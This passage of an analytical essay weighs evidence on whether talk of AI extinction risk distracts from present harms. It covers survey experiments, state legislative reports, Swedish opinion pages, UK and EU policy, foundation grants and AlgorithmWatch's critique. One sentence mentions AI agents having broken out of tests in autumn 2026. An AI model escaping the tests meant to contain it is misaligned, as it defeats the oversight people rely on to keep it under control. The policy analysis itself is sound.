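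The most direct test of distraction is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants in the February experiment rated what AI could cause. Those in the May experiment rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter, and those in the June experiment rated all three.

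The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 3,000 (US) | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| AI can cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
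| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would make three or four of them look true (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After correcting for this, three of the effects in the table remain clear. Extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause existential harm, in both February and June. In February they also raised belief in immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction.

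The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only result that looks like distraction. Its p-value after correction was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. The June experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly as a replication, had more participants and found a small rise. The p-value of 0.45 for that rise implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true June effect could plausibly lie between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A fall as large as May's is unlikely among Americans, but a small one is possible. British readers may react differently, since half of May's participants were British and none of June's were.

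Hoes and Gilardi call the effects on concern about immediate harms mixed, which is more cautious than their title. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Some supporters of AI safety went further, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

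The experiments don't prove that news about extinction doesn't distract people from immediate harms, because they compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction takes the place of another story, perhaps one about biased hiring software, so the better comparison is with readers of headlines about immediate harms. Participants could also rate every danger a 10. The first two surveys asked them to rank harms as well, which forces a choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting can't show the effect of years of coverage.

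Other surveys suggest that concern about extinction from AI was not displacing many of the public's other concerns. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without offering a list. It estimates that 9% of adults would name AI, against 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 37% for pandemics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning organisations, concluded that extinction messages had not produced sustained mobilisation and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. All of these findings predate the autumn of 2026, when company executives called for a slowdown after AI agents had broken out of tests, and people may respond differently now.

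### Legislators' time and funders' budgets

Public concern is a poor measure of what the critics have in mind, because a person can worry about two dangers as easily as one, while a committee has limited hearing days and a foundation has a limited budget. Suppose that a legislator's staff spend 12 hours a week on AI, all of it on present harms, and that talk of extinction leads them to spend 4 hours on catastrophes. Present harms lose a third of their time if the total stays at 12 hours, but none if the same talk makes AI a bigger subject and the total rises to 16. Ratings of concern on a ten-point scale can't distinguish these two outcomes.

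The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but as leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied legislators by comparing the risks in reports from 18 state committees on AI with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database of over 700 risks from 65 research documents. Most of the reports were published in 2024 or 2025.

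| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Overreliance on AI | 32% | 27% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

Two or three of these reports mentioned mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction took over legislators' agendas after 2023. Discrimination competed for space with the promise of AI instead. Eleven of the committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work, and the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks in almost every area. Under agriculture they listed no risks.

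The evidence has gaps. Many of these committees were supposed to advise on how state governments should use AI, so they would naturally focus on privacy and bias. California, whose legislature spent more time on frontier models than any other, is represented only by a 2023 report on generative AI. The research documents also set a high standard for comparison, since their purpose was to classify risks. But the same researchers cite a count of more than 131 state AI laws by 2024. None of those can have been a frontier safety law like SB 53, because California passed the first such law in 2025. A count of laws does not measure their strength, and states might have passed more without the argument over SB 1047.

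The pattern is similar in Swedish opinion pages. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not about risk. After the release of ChatGPT, articles on short-term risks increased faster than those on long-term risks. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none of the 11 articles on long-term risks, and one mathematician wrote 4 of them. The sample is small, and it can't show how many articles on present harms Swedes would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written a 2023 opinion piece whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, so a colleague coded that piece to avoid a conflict of interest.

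The critics have better examples in Europe. The British government organised the first global AI summit around frontier models, and three of its four discussions of risk covered misuse, loss of control or unpredictable advances. The government defended this by saying that other international bodies already dealt with bias and misinformation. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Longtermists probably had little to do with that decision, because Britain was by then courting the Trump administration. In Brussels, according to AI Accountability Lab, successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. The code's chapter on safety and security survived. The lab blames industry, which took part in the drafting,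 but one would expect the same result if attention to catastrophic risks had displaced other concerns.

Companies take up much more of officials' time than longtermists do. Wei and colleagues cite counts from 2023 showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington, and that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

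The evidence on funders' budgets is thinner. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled from $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the big companies, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms, though they set no timetable. Two organisations are a small sample, and foundations plan grants months ahead. Still, the rise came in the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, when a distraction effect should have begun to reduce such funding.

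If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, he would probably have given his money to malaria or farm animal causes, as he already does with much of it, rather than to groups that campaign against biased software. Longtermist grants can still tilt a field by paying for more researchers on one side, even if they take no money away from the other.

### AlgorithmWatch's case against the AGI debate

The fullest argument that longtermism diverts institutions comes from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists weigh them. They argue that when future generations dominate the calculation, it leaves no room for rights that nobody may violate, whatever the benefit. They conclude that concern for the present and concern for the future cannot simply coexist, because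 "one framework is designed to override the other".

This describes fairly well how a strict longtermist sets priorities, and it helps explain the movement's silence on copyright and wages. It explains less about governments, because legislators who have never accepted the calculation can ignore it, as the 18 state committees evidently did.

Loi and colleagues also explain why companies might like longtermism. If AI stays under control, the companies' profits are safe, and if it escapes control, profits no longer matter, so a warning about extinction never threatens next year's earnings. But this argument leaves out the cost of reducing the risk, which companies have to pay now. SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with catastrophes, and OpenAI registered lobbyists against it.

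Loi and colleagues' objection about causes is harder to answer. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They think longtermists neglect this route to disaster because it is harder to model than a misaligned machine, but concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups covers part of this ground, but it began with small groups seizing power rather than the everyday violations that AlgorithmWatch investigates.

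As evidence that attention has shifted, they cite job advertisements and a fellowship. On 29 August 2025 they looked through vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic and found fewer research posts on social effects than on speculative dangers. These advertisements come from a single day and reflect the companies' priorities, not those of governments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the distraction argument, suggests that ChatGPT could have caused both the surge of investment in AI and the surge of worry about it, in which case the worry need not have fed the hype. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

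In 2022 an Open Philanthropy programme placed a fellow, Max Katz, in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, later chose Heinrich as one of four senators to lead the Senate's work on AI policy, which consisted mainly of closed forums in 2023. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence, and it was, although Katz's placement came before Schumer chose Heinrich. The results were modest. Of the nine forums, one dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In May 2024 the four senators published a plan calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence, and left the writing of any rules to Senate committees.
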